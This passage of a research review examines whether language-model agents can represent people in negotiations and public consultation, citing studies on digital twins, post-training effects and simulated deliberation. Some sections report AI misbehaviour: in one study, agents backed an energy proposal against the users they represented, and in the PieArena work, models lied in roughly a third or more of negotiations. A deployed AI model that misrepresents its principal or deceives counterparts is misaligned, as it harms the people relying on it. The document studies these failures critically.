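Afterwards, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. Fell also gave them and their agents a new set of scenarios and compared their answers. Some agents always matched the direction of their person's opinion, while at least one was almost always wrong. The agents did best on questions where people mostly agreed with one another, which is where a personal description matters least.

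One scenario proposed slowing electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents stressed the benefits for the electricity grid. A utility that relied on such agents to approve a similar plan would overestimate public support for it. The agents also never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did.

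Participants couldn't have seen this pattern because each saw only one agent. When they rated their agents, they also hadn't seen the agents' answers to the new scenarios, so they based their praise on an interview in which most tests had ended well. Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People may value something more because they helped make it, and may accept a flattering general description as a personal one. The interview gives people control over an agent, but it can also make them less inclined to check it.

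Twelve people are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and Fell did no statistical tests. People can also answer the same question differently on different days, especially about an unfamiliar subject such as energy tariffs, so some mismatches may not be agent errors. The study is better evidence that people's trust in an agent doesn't always match its accuracy than of how often the two differ.

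### Preferences that change during the discussion

Even an agent that has recorded its user's opinion perfectly may not represent the view the user would have reached by taking part in the negotiation. The factory's owner, for example, might learn from the mayor that a care home depends on the town's supply, and offer 13 megawatts instead of 12. An agent briefed the day before would still offer 12.

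Anthis and colleagues asked people to divide the budget before and after each process. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. The change with agents was about 90% as large, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

This partly answers the objection, since people can evidently change their minds without joining the discussion. But these participants followed the process as it happened and answered questions about it, while a HABERMOLT user may never read the discussion. The result supports a service that shows people the arguments, but it provides little evidence about one that sends them only the final policy.

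Some of the change may have nothing to do with either process, because people who divide 100 points twice seldom give exactly the same numbers. No comparison group simply answered twice, so it is unclear how much of the 15.4 or the 13.9 is ordinary inconsistency. Subtracting that inconsistency from both figures would make the 1.5-point difference a larger share of the remaining change, so the 90% may be too high.

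Whatever their cause, the changes are large compared with the 6.2 points that simulated personas gained from having an agent. A representative that exactly reproduced its user's opening budget would have been about 14 points away from the user's final budget. If the discussion disproved a user's reason for a position, the study's agents could argue for something else, as long as they presented it as a guess about what the user would think.

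An agent that adapts may follow its user's reasoning, or it may drift towards the model's usual opinion, and the user may then drift with it. Several of Fell's participants thought their agent's answer was better than their own, and some adopted it. The 15.4-point shift in the budget study came from discussions in which every other participant was an AI agent. The owner might respond differently to a person, such as a mayor who has visited the care home.

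## Whether stronger models or more personal data narrow the gap

Fell's agents were wrong about how the people they represented viewed car charging, even though each agent drew on a survey and an hour-long interview. More personal data or a stronger model might have made them more accurate. Researchers have tested both possibilities, but mostly on single questions rather than negotiations.

### Five hundred answers from each person

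If personal data helps, it should help digital twins, which are models of real individuals built from their earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans. Each person had spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then answered new questions in 19 studies, on subjects such as online privacy, misinformation and hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 read each person's earlier answers and answered the new questions as if it were that person. *Science Advances* later published the study, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

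The team chose 164 outcomes in advance and measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. To see how much the personal record helped, the team also ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and political party, and separately with no personal information.

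| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With the full record, the model was only 0.014 more accurate than with no personal information, and its lead over the model given only demographic facts could be due to chance (p = 0.37). It scored 0.748 with the full record, but random answers score 0.629. The full record and the demographic facts each closed 32% of the distance between random and perfect answers, while the model with no personal information closed 28%. An earlier test, in which the same twins reached 88% of people's own consistency, included no such comparison.

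### The right order at the wrong level

The full record improved correlation more than accuracy. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers, and it can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose, adapting an example from the paper, that one factory owner would give up at most 10 megawatts and another at most 14. A model with only demographic facts might guess 12 for both. With the full record, it might guess 12 and 16. The average error is 2 megawatts in both cases, but the second pair of guesses puts the owners in the right order.

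That could help a utility decide which of 5,000 households to approach first, although a correlation of 0.197 is weak even for this purpose. It is little use with the only glass factory in the region, because the utility needs to know how much power the owner would actually give up. If the owner's limit is 10 megawatts and the twin would give up 12, the twin would sign deals that the owner rejects.

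The twins' averages were also off, by about a third of a standard deviation for a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would estimate the average about as well. Planners who want to know how willing households are on average might therefore learn as much by calling ten of them as by simulating 5,000 twins.

To test whether the data or the model limited accuracy, the team trained a conventional statistical model on other people's answers to each new question. Even when trained on the full records of 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that 500 of a person's answers contain only limited information about how that person will answer a new question. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't help. The best result among the language models, a correlation of 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

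Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reached a similar conclusion with a much larger collection of psychology experiments. Telling models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any questionnaire answers, barely changed how well the models predicted that person's choices.

These results concern data that is mostly unrelated to the question being predicted. In Agora, by contrast, the interviews covered the same policies the model was later tested on, and its predictions were right 82% of the time. An owner's agent would probably benefit more from one question about the furnace than from 500 about the owner's personality.

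### Five distortions, and the people they affect most

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Where twins did differ, they relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. The answers of a twin with the full record differed from those of a twin with only demographic facts by 13% of the scale on average, and from the real person's by 25%.

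Accuracy also varied between groups, which the team calls representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. The twins had ideological biases too. Their answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they simulated.

The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and avoid common errors of judgement. People tend to stay with a default option. Twins didn't show this tendency in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a famous older one, probably because the model had learned the published result. In the power-cut talks, a twin that trusts the mayor and never misjudges the blackouts might accept a deal that the real owner would reject out of suspicion.

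The synthetic respondents in the Pew Research Center's test were also digital twins. Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* that the errors were among the worst for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*.

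Exaggerated differences could create a dispute where none exists. Suppose 70% of homeowners and 55% of tenants would accept the utility's energy-saving plan, but 95% of the homeowners' twins and 30% of the tenants' twins accept it. The council might then insist on special terms for tenants, most of whom would have accepted the original plan.

More description can make a simulation worse. Hu and colleagues found that models predicted the answers of specific groups less well than those of the general population. SimBench scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt described people by how religious they were, and by 1.2 points when it gave their gender. The study used questions chosen because groups differ strongly on them, so the usual loss is probably smaller. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University that worked on the twins, also reports that richer descriptions of people can push simulated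 results in a progressive direction.

### How training for good answers narrows them

A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text. Its training penalises it for giving a low probability to anything people wrote, so it has to reflect a range of views. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

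In a common form of post-training, the ideal result follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

The number β sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model playing factory owners accepts an offer 60% of the time and refuses it 40% of the time, as real owners do. If raters score "accept" one point higher than "refuse" and β is 0.5, the weight on accepting rises to 0.6 × e², or 4.43, while the weight on refusing stays at 0.4. The model now accepts 92% of the time, while real owners still accept 60% of the time.

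Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on SimBench and found this pattern. On questions where most people agreed, post-training raised the score by as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and eventually turned into a loss. The turning point they report corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24% on a yes-or-no question. The households in the earlier example split 62% to 38% on the energy-saving plan, which is in the range where post-training lowers the score.

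Post-training still helped overall, because it also made models better at following the question. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added about 6.5 points directly and subtracted 1.7 by narrowing the range of answers.

### Larger, newer and more thoughtful models

Larger models scored higher on SimBench, but each further gain required multiplying the model's size. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning (0.94), and much less with scores on advanced mathematics (0.48). General ability did not reliably predict how well models imitated customers on the User-Sim Index.

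*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested 85 small models with different amounts of training. More training improved many predictions of opinions and behaviour, but it didn't bring the models closer to human biases such as risk aversion. This matters for negotiation because risk aversion can affect whether people accept a deal. In deciding whether to sign, the factory's owner must choose between a certain loss of 12 megawatts and a gamble on how the blackouts will affect the furnace.

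Binz and colleagues' results are less favourable to newer assistants. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured the probability each model assigned to each person's responses. Base models almost always predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

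These effects are small but growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss from instruction training rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The newer assistants therefore seem to contain better models of human behaviour, which post-training increasingly obscures. The comparison requires public base models, so it leaves out the leading commercial systems.

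Narrower answers can't be the whole explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also became less accurate at picking people's most likely response. A model that gave the most common human answer every time would not have lost that accuracy.

SimBench and Psych-201 used different measures, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether post-training helps. On SimBench, post-trained models wrote down percentages, such as 60% for one option and 40% for another. Hu and colleagues found that this worked much better than reading the percentages off the probabilities the models gave to each answer. Binz and colleagues' measure for Psych-201 was closer to the second method. A post-trained model may therefore describe a divided group better than it can act as a random member of it. Planners who want to know how many households would accept a plan are better off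 asking for the percentage, but a simulated negotiation requires each agent to act.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has had mixed results. On SimBench, it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raised o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. It also did not fix Andric's regulatory talks. But *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar et al., 2026) found that reasoning made models more like people in how they built up beliefs from evidence and turned those beliefs into choices. The models still differed from people in how they gathered the evidence. Negotiators do this by asking questions and testing offers, so an agent could weigh the mayor's answers as a person would but ask different questions.

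### Better than the students, and less like them

A stronger model may bargain better but imitate people less well. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from a negotiation course at an American business school. In one, an employer and a job candidate negotiate several terms, such as salary and start date, and both can gain if each gives way on what matters less to them. The researchers gave each deal a normalised score for how much the two sides together gained compared with having no deal.

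The 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874. GPT-5, playing both sides, averaged 0.960, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800. In other exercises, students negotiated against AI agents, and GPT-5 matched or beat them even though the students had trained for a semester.

But Grok-3, which averaged 0.854, would have been better for forecasting the students' deals. The researchers then gave the models extra tools for tracking the other side's priorities and planning ahead. The tools raised Claude Opus 4.5's average to 0.903, which brought it closer to the students. They raised Grok-3's average to 0.962, which made it a better negotiator but a worse stand-in for a student, because improvement makes a model more like people only until it reaches their level.

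Even a match on this score would show only that models and students created similar combined gains. They could still have divided those gains differently or reached their deals in different ways. By the researchers' measure, GPT-5.2 lied in about 34% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in about 40%.

### Training a model to behave like people

If post-training causes part of the problem, developers could train models on what people do instead of on what raters like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model that an earlier project had trained on human choices in psychology experiments. On experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model, more than twice the average loss from instruction training.

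The benefit doesn't carry over to every test. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, better than its base model but well below the 16.6 that the same base model reached with ordinary instruction training. When Peng and colleagues built their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suspect that its older base model may be partly responsible.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares several ways to make a model's replies more like human ones. Asking a model to write like an ordinary Reddit user changed its replies only a little, and training it to prefer human replies to its own had small or inconsistent effects. Training it directly on human replies removed much more of the difference. *OmniSimulator* (2026) trains small models on structured explanations of why real users acted as they did, keeping only explanations consistent with what the user chose. On a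 benchmark of online behaviour, such as responses to videos and advertisements, one model's average score rose from 30.8 to 41.4.

Another approach trains the model with written criticism. In Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, a small model called DITTO writes a reply, and a second language model explains what was wrong with it. DITTO then tries again using the criticism, and training rewards the better attempts so that it eventually needs no criticism. Its average score across ten tasks rose from 0.533 to 0.726, above GPT-5.4's 0.663. Ordinary training with numerical rewards reached 0.678, so the criticism accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

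However, many of the ten tasks don't measure how closely a model resembles real people. Some test whether it can work out who believes what in a story, which people often get wrong. Another is about the choices of characters in novels. In the task closest to negotiation, two agents pursue private goals in conversation, and DITTO's score rose from 0.277 to 0.470. But another language model gave the score, partly for achieving those goals, so DITTO may have become more effective in conversation without behaving more like a typical person.

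### Models that return probabilities

Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested a newer kind of system that writes no text. A decision model reads a situation and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The team compared ten decision models with eight language models on three sets of human data:

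- answers from 1,000 American households about how they would change their spending if their income rose or fell by 10%
- choices in five classic economic games, including the ultimatum game
- decisions by real applicants for call-centre work, who chose between a standard office job and a more or less flexible one at various wages

The four leading decision models matched the spread of human choices better than the language models did in all three studies. On the spending survey, an even split across the seven options would have been closer to the human spread than all but two of the language models were. In the job experiment, the choices of both the applicants and the decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other as the pay gap changed, while the language models tended to switch all at once.

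Decision models had no consistent advantage in predicting the most typical answer to the spending questions, and were worse at it in the games. The comparison also somewhat favours the decision models, because the language models had to give one answer at a time, and Hu and colleagues had found that language models do better when they state percentages. In the job experiment, 25% to 30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random. The team removed this inattention before comparing the results, so the match applies only to attentive applicants. All the human data appeared before the models were trained, so their training may have included it.

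A decision model could simulate a party's choice to accept, refuse or walk out of a negotiation. It can choose only from the options it receives, so it couldn't suggest that the shopping centre turn off its signs.

### From one answer to a whole negotiation

Most of this evidence concerns single answers, and errors in single answers don't always lead to errors in the outcome of a negotiation. Sometimes they cancel, as in the chip game, where one GPT-4o agent gained what another gave away. If the factory's agent and the town's agent are both too willing to give up an extra megawatt, they may still settle on the split the real parties would have chosen.

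Errors can also compound. Suppose real talks have a 5% chance of collapsing on each turn, and simulated talks have a 1% chance. A test of single turns would show a difference of only 4 percentage points, but over 24 turns, 71% of the real talks would collapse (1 − 0.95²⁴), compared with 21% of the simulated ones.

A simulation can get the outcome wrong even if its model predicts single answers perfectly. Suppose 40% of factory owners would accept 13 megawatts and the other 60% would refuse however often the utility asked. A decision model that returns a 40% chance of acceptance matches them exactly on a single offer. But if the utility repeats its offer on five turns and the simulation draws a fresh answer each time, 92% of the simulated owners will have accepted by the end (1 − 0.6⁵), instead of 40%. The error arises because the simulation treats every owner as undecided, when in fact some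 would always refuse. To avoid this, designers could fix which kind of owner each agent is at the start of a run.

The study closest to real bargaining suggests that the history of play matters. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds. In some games, players divided a sum that shrank with delay or haggled over a price, while others involved trust or cooperation. The models read the game so far and predicted the person's next move. Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in the bargaining game and 25 of 26 in the price negotiation. Describing the player as selfish or emotional in the prompt didn't close the gap.

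Post-trained models, however, predicted better in the first round and in games with only one round. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models how people think one should behave, which predicts behavior well until a player has been cheated or refused and starts to retaliate. A planner who chose a model for its accuracy on single questions could therefore pick the wrong one for the later stages of a negotiation.

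These counts show how often base models did better, but not by how much. In most of the games, people were unknowingly playing against language models, and they might have reacted differently to human opponents. The models also saw the real history before every prediction, as in the clone test that Jarrett and colleagues criticise, so their errors could not compound.

Base models are also hard to use as negotiators. They made usable predictions only when the prompt ended in a structured form with a blank for the decision, and failed when the prompt was in ordinary language. A designer could have an assistant model write the factory's messages and a base model decide when to accept. But Shapira and colleagues tested only predictions, so it is unknown whether the two models together would reach the same deals as people.

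## What a simulated agreement can tell a decision-maker

The utility has to plan for next winter before researchers settle these questions. Suppose its simulated talks end with the factory giving up 12 megawatts. How accurate the simulation has to be depends on how the planners use that result. A list of possible objections is useful even if half of them are wrong, but a forecast that the owner will sign has to be right about this particular owner.

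### Finding options and objections

A simulation needs to match real negotiations least closely when planners use it for suggestions, because they can check each one with the real parties, as they could with the complaint about the shopping centre's signs.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) measured how many real objections models find. American agencies invite public comments on proposed regulations, and the team had models comment on 558 of these proposals. GPT-5 made 38% of the points that people made. When it wrote as seven personas, including a labour union and a company, it made 60%, mostly because it wrote far more. Only about 20% of its points matched a real commenter's, so planners would have to sift through many that didn't.

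The models also missed some kinds of objection more than others. GPT-5-mini opposed the proposal in 5% of its claims and seldom argued from experience, whereas people opposed it in 30% of theirs. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. The utility's planners could therefore get many suggested amendments but no warning that the furnace workers think the whole scheme is dangerous. The models commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on fewer than half, so simulated comments are a poor guide to where opposition will be strongest.

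### Emergency plans for a graduation ceremony

Officials can also learn from a simulation that is wrong, if they know enough to notice the errors. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Yuxuan Li, Sauvik Das and Hirokazu Shirado spent 16 months with the emergency team of an American university. They worked mainly with five officials: a senior director for disaster recovery, a senior director for the university's reputation, the director for social media and two emergency specialists. The team usually adapted the previous year's plans and discussed changes in meetings, and it did not promise to use the simulations.

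| Version | Agents | What the researchers simulated | How the officials responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students reacting online to a lockdown | Doubted it, because they had no way to check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Listed what was missing, including bottlenecks, disabled people and volunteers |
| 3 | 3,000 | A storm evacuation with aisles, bottlenecks and volunteers | Used recordings to train volunteers |
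| 4 | 13,000 | The full crowd, including families | Judged that the routine exit matched their experience |
| 5 | 13,000 | Storms and bomb threats, with different exits and instructions | Changed procedures and training |

The project moved from online rumours to graduation because the ceremony happens every year and anyone can watch the crowd leave. While watching the third version, one senior director noticed that the worst delays began well before the exits. Students heading for distant gates ran into each other there, which suggested where volunteers should stand.

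The researchers then watched the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half the crowd were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulation had no families, so the researchers rebuilt it. In the new version, GPT-4.1 chose where each agent went and wrote its messages, and a conventional program moved the agent through the crowd.

For the final version, the researchers measured how long it took 80% of the agents to leave. Moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time by 23%. One official suggested another exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea when the simulation showed it was less efficient. The proposal to open the northwest exit went to a feasibility review, while the officials adopted separate procedures for different emergencies and began training volunteers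 to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones.

The officials found the simulation useful even without an exact forecast. They could compare the simulated time for a routine exit with the 20 minutes they were used to. The simulation's mistakes also reminded them of things they knew but hadn't mentioned in interviews, such as how families find each other at landmarks. One senior director called the system "as good as the information that we provide". The officials also had authority over most of the decisions, although the police take command in a bomb threat.

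The evidence that the simulation was accurate is weaker. The researchers rebuilt the fourth version after watching the ceremony they compared it with, so the match wasn't an independent test. Nobody observed a real emergency, and the study didn't test whether the new procedures make people safer. When the team dropped the exit behind the stage, it relied on the simulation to forecast which exit would work better.

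The agents also had to leave a stadium rather than reach an agreement. The utility could still use the method by showing the factory's owner a simulated transcript and asking what is missing from it.

### Rehearsing a meeting

Negotiators can rehearse, as the volunteers did in their training. A practice partner has to respond plausibly and raise difficult points, but not as often as a real opponent would. The mayor could practise defending the swimming pool's closure ten times in an afternoon. *Too Human to Model* (2025) lists training and role-play among the "comfort zones" for language-model agents.

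The measured benefits of AI coaching are modest. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) reports an experiment with 267 people, and *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) describes its design. Participants prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used Trucey, an AI coach that combines advice from negotiation theory with a practice conversation, some used ChatGPT, and some read the same theory in a handbook. Trucey reduced fear by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than ChatGPT, but the handbook left people feeling more empowered than either AI system. In interviews, people said they wanted an overview before specific advice, which a turn-by-turn conversation doesn't give them. The main measures were fear, empowerment and ease of use, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone negotiated better afterwards.

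Practice with an agent could also teach bad habits. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real chatbot users leave more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely quit. A mayor who has practised only with agents might push harder than the factory's manager will tolerate. Designers could have the agent quit some sessions.

### Forecasting whether a proposal will pass

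A forecast needs much more fidelity, because the agents have to respond differently to proposals that will pass and proposals that will fail. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a third of proposals win approval, and the agents accept 90% of those that later pass and 60% of those that later fail. Out of 300 proposals, the results would be:

| | Later passes | Later fails | Total |
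|---|---|---|---|
| Agents accept | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| Agents reject | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Of the 210 proposals that the agents accept, 90 pass. The agents' acceptance therefore raises the chance of approval only from 33% to 43%, so an accepted proposal is still more likely to fail than to pass. Their rejection is more informative, because only 10 of the 90 rejected proposals pass, or 11%.

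The general rule uses odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

odds after a yes = odds before × (acceptance rate for proposals that pass ÷ acceptance rate for proposals that fail)

Here the odds start at 1 to 2 and the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 2, a 43% chance. If the agents accept everything, both rates are 100% and the ratio is 1, so the chance stays at 33% even though the agents accepted every proposal that passed. Agents that are too eager to agree come close to this case.

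A simulated yes is an even less reliable sign of success when success is rare. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* counts 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. With the same acceptance rates, a simulated yes would raise a bill's chance of becoming law only to 3.7%.

The forecast's value also depends on how much a failed proposal costs. Suppose a successful proposal gains the utility £100,000, a failed one costs it C, and making no proposal costs nothing. The utility should then go ahead when the chance of approval is above C ÷ (£100,000 + C).

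| Cost of a failed proposal | Best policy without the simulation | Best policy with it | Average gain per proposal considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | Propose everything | Propose everything | £0 |
| £20,000 | Propose everything | Drop those the agents reject | £2,000 |
| £50,000 | Break even either way | Propose those the agents accept | £10,000 |
| £60,000 | Propose nothing | Propose those the agents accept | £6,000 |
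| £100,000 | Propose nothing | Propose nothing | £0 |

The simulation is useful only when its result would change the utility's decision, which in this example means when failure costs between £12,500 and £75,000. If failure costs less than that, the utility should try even the proposals that the agents reject. If it costs more, the utility shouldn't try even the proposals they accept, because a 43% chance of success is too low.

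A simpler forecast may also do better. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* tested forecasts on 99 bills, 38 of which passed. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bills that passed and bills that failed. The invented simulator above would score 65%, and one that always predicts passage would score 50%. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the US Congress or another legislature scored 86%. A model given the bill's text scored 80%, or 89% when it was also given a list of earlier events. A system of several agents scored 96%, but 64% of the bills predated its models' training, so the training data may have included many of the results.

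### Replacing consultation

To replace consultation, a simulation would have to reproduce the views of everyone affected and how those views change in discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this against a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents, and had them debate in groups of six, using six different models.

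Among panel members who took a side, 57% favoured resuming before they received any information, and 59% did at the end. Between 29% and 89% of the agents favoured resuming at the start, depending on the model. After the debates, most agents opposed it with all six models. Agents that could not see one another's messages ended within 9 points of those that debated, so much of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on other agents. The real panel had three days with experts and moderators, while the agents had short summaries and three rounds of debate, which may explain part of the difference. But an official who used any of these simulations in place of the panel would have received the opposite recommendation.

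*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that simulated opinion should be compared with what would realistically happen without it. If an agency would otherwise consult nobody, or hear mainly from commercial and political interests, even imprecise simulated opinion might help. The paper accepts that the case for real consultation is stronger when the stakes are high or a decision deeply affects minority groups. The argument hardly applies to the factory, since the utility can phone the owner. It is more plausible for thousands of households, though a short survey may be affordable even then.

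More accurate simulations wouldn't remove the objection about authority, so Luo and colleagues require participation and a named person who is accountable for the decision.

### Five steps before relying on a result

Before the first run, the planners should write down what they will use the simulation for, what will count as approval and which result would change their decision. *SIRIS* (2026), a paper on simulated computer systems, notes that engineers assess a simulator's fidelity relative to its intended use. A fixed plan also prevents planners from redrafting a proposal until the agents accept it. If the agents accept 60% of the proposals that real people would reject, and each answer is independent, the chance that they accept at least one of three such drafts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The planners need a meeting to write the plan, and they give up the freedom to reinterpret the result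 later.

Next, the planners should test the simulation on past proposals, because they can't interpret a simulated yes without knowing how often the agents accept proposals that failed. A small test gives only a rough estimate of that rate. If the agents accept 12 of 20 failed proposals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Even if the 90% rate for successful proposals were exact, the chance of approval after a simulated yes could then be anywhere from 37% to 54%. The test mainly requires staff time, since someone has to find the records, including those of forgotten failures, and write each brief without hindsight.

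A model may have learned the outcome of a past case from its training data. A common check is whether it does better on events from before its training ended, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this can't establish whether it memorised the answers. Four of five leading models did better on older questions even though every question was resolved after their training ended. A model has more information about the months near the end of its training, so its accuracy can fall on later events even if it memorised no answers. A more informative check compares the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events.

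Even a vague memory of the outcome can also make a model's forecast look more skilful than it is. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, moving a forecast halfway from a guess made without that memory to the true answer removes 75% of the squared error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that news reports favour events that happened, and that search tools can return later information despite date limits. The utility's private files may therefore be a better test than famous disputes.

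The planners should also vary the prompts and models, because a result that depends on one setting is weak evidence about the parties. In Andric's simulations, a notebook prompt alone turned failure into agreement. Extra runs are cheap. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran more than 1,000 simulated auctions with GPT-4o for under $400. The bigger drawback is that the planners may end up with conflicting answers and no forecast. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a forecast is right, since all six in the reactor study ended on the wrong side.

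A small human trial with the same briefs can expose errors that the models share. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) recommends treating negotiations between AI agents as informative about human negotiations but not interchangeable with them. It also recommends using a smaller human sample to correct the results of many simulated runs.

Such a trial need not be expensive. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of online volunteers each received $3 for a session of about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to $3. At the maximum rate of $18 an hour, fifteen groups of three could spend an hour on the power-cut talks for $810, before the recruitment site's fees. Laboratory studies cost more. Shah and colleagues estimate the cost of a human auction study comparable to theirs at about $15,000. Paid volunteers would also not face the real risk of losing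 a furnace.

Finally, the planners should show the finished terms to the owner, the town and anyone else whose consent the deal needs, and let them refuse. Only they can supply the megawatts, and the brief may have left something out. The volunteers in the online study had a similar choice. After they negotiated, an AI system drafted an improved agreement, which they could adopt or reject, and their bonus depended on the final terms. For the utility, this step requires more meetings, causes delay and could end the deal. But if someone refuses on Thursday, there is still time to negotiate again before Monday evening, when a refusal would mean blackouts.

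### When no past cases exist

The utility may never have negotiated an emergency cut, which would leave it with no real case to compare with its simulation. The university's team had the same problem with bomb threats. It simulated the routine exit first and moved to emergencies once that looked right, which the researchers call a "trust bootstrap". The utility could start with talks it holds every year, such as those over maintenance shutdowns. But success there would be evidence only for the parts of the simulation that the two situations share. A simulation might reproduce how the factory schedules its shifts and still misjudge how its owner behaves when the furnace is at risk.

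Published experiments on similar choices offer another partial test. Shah and colleagues compared five models with people in several kinds of auction. The models usually got the size of people's errors wrong, and often the direction. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, people tend to bid too much, but most models that erred bid too little. Yet three of the models reproduced which auction formats people find harder. Shah and colleagues recommend checking a panel of models against known human rankings, using it to rank designs, and then testing the best designs on people. The utility might use agents to compare an offer of compensation with an offer of a day's notice, without trusting the predicted number of megawatts. Nobody has shown that rankings are as accurate in negotiations, so the planners would still need a human trial.

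Without a relevant test, the planners shouldn't attach a probability to a simulated agreement. They can still use the transcripts to prepare questions and practise the meeting, and they can make the first real proposal small enough that they could recover if it failed. For example, they could ask the factory and the town to cut 2 megawatts on one mild evening, with either free to withdraw. This would take some planning and reduce output, but it would give the utility its first real case.
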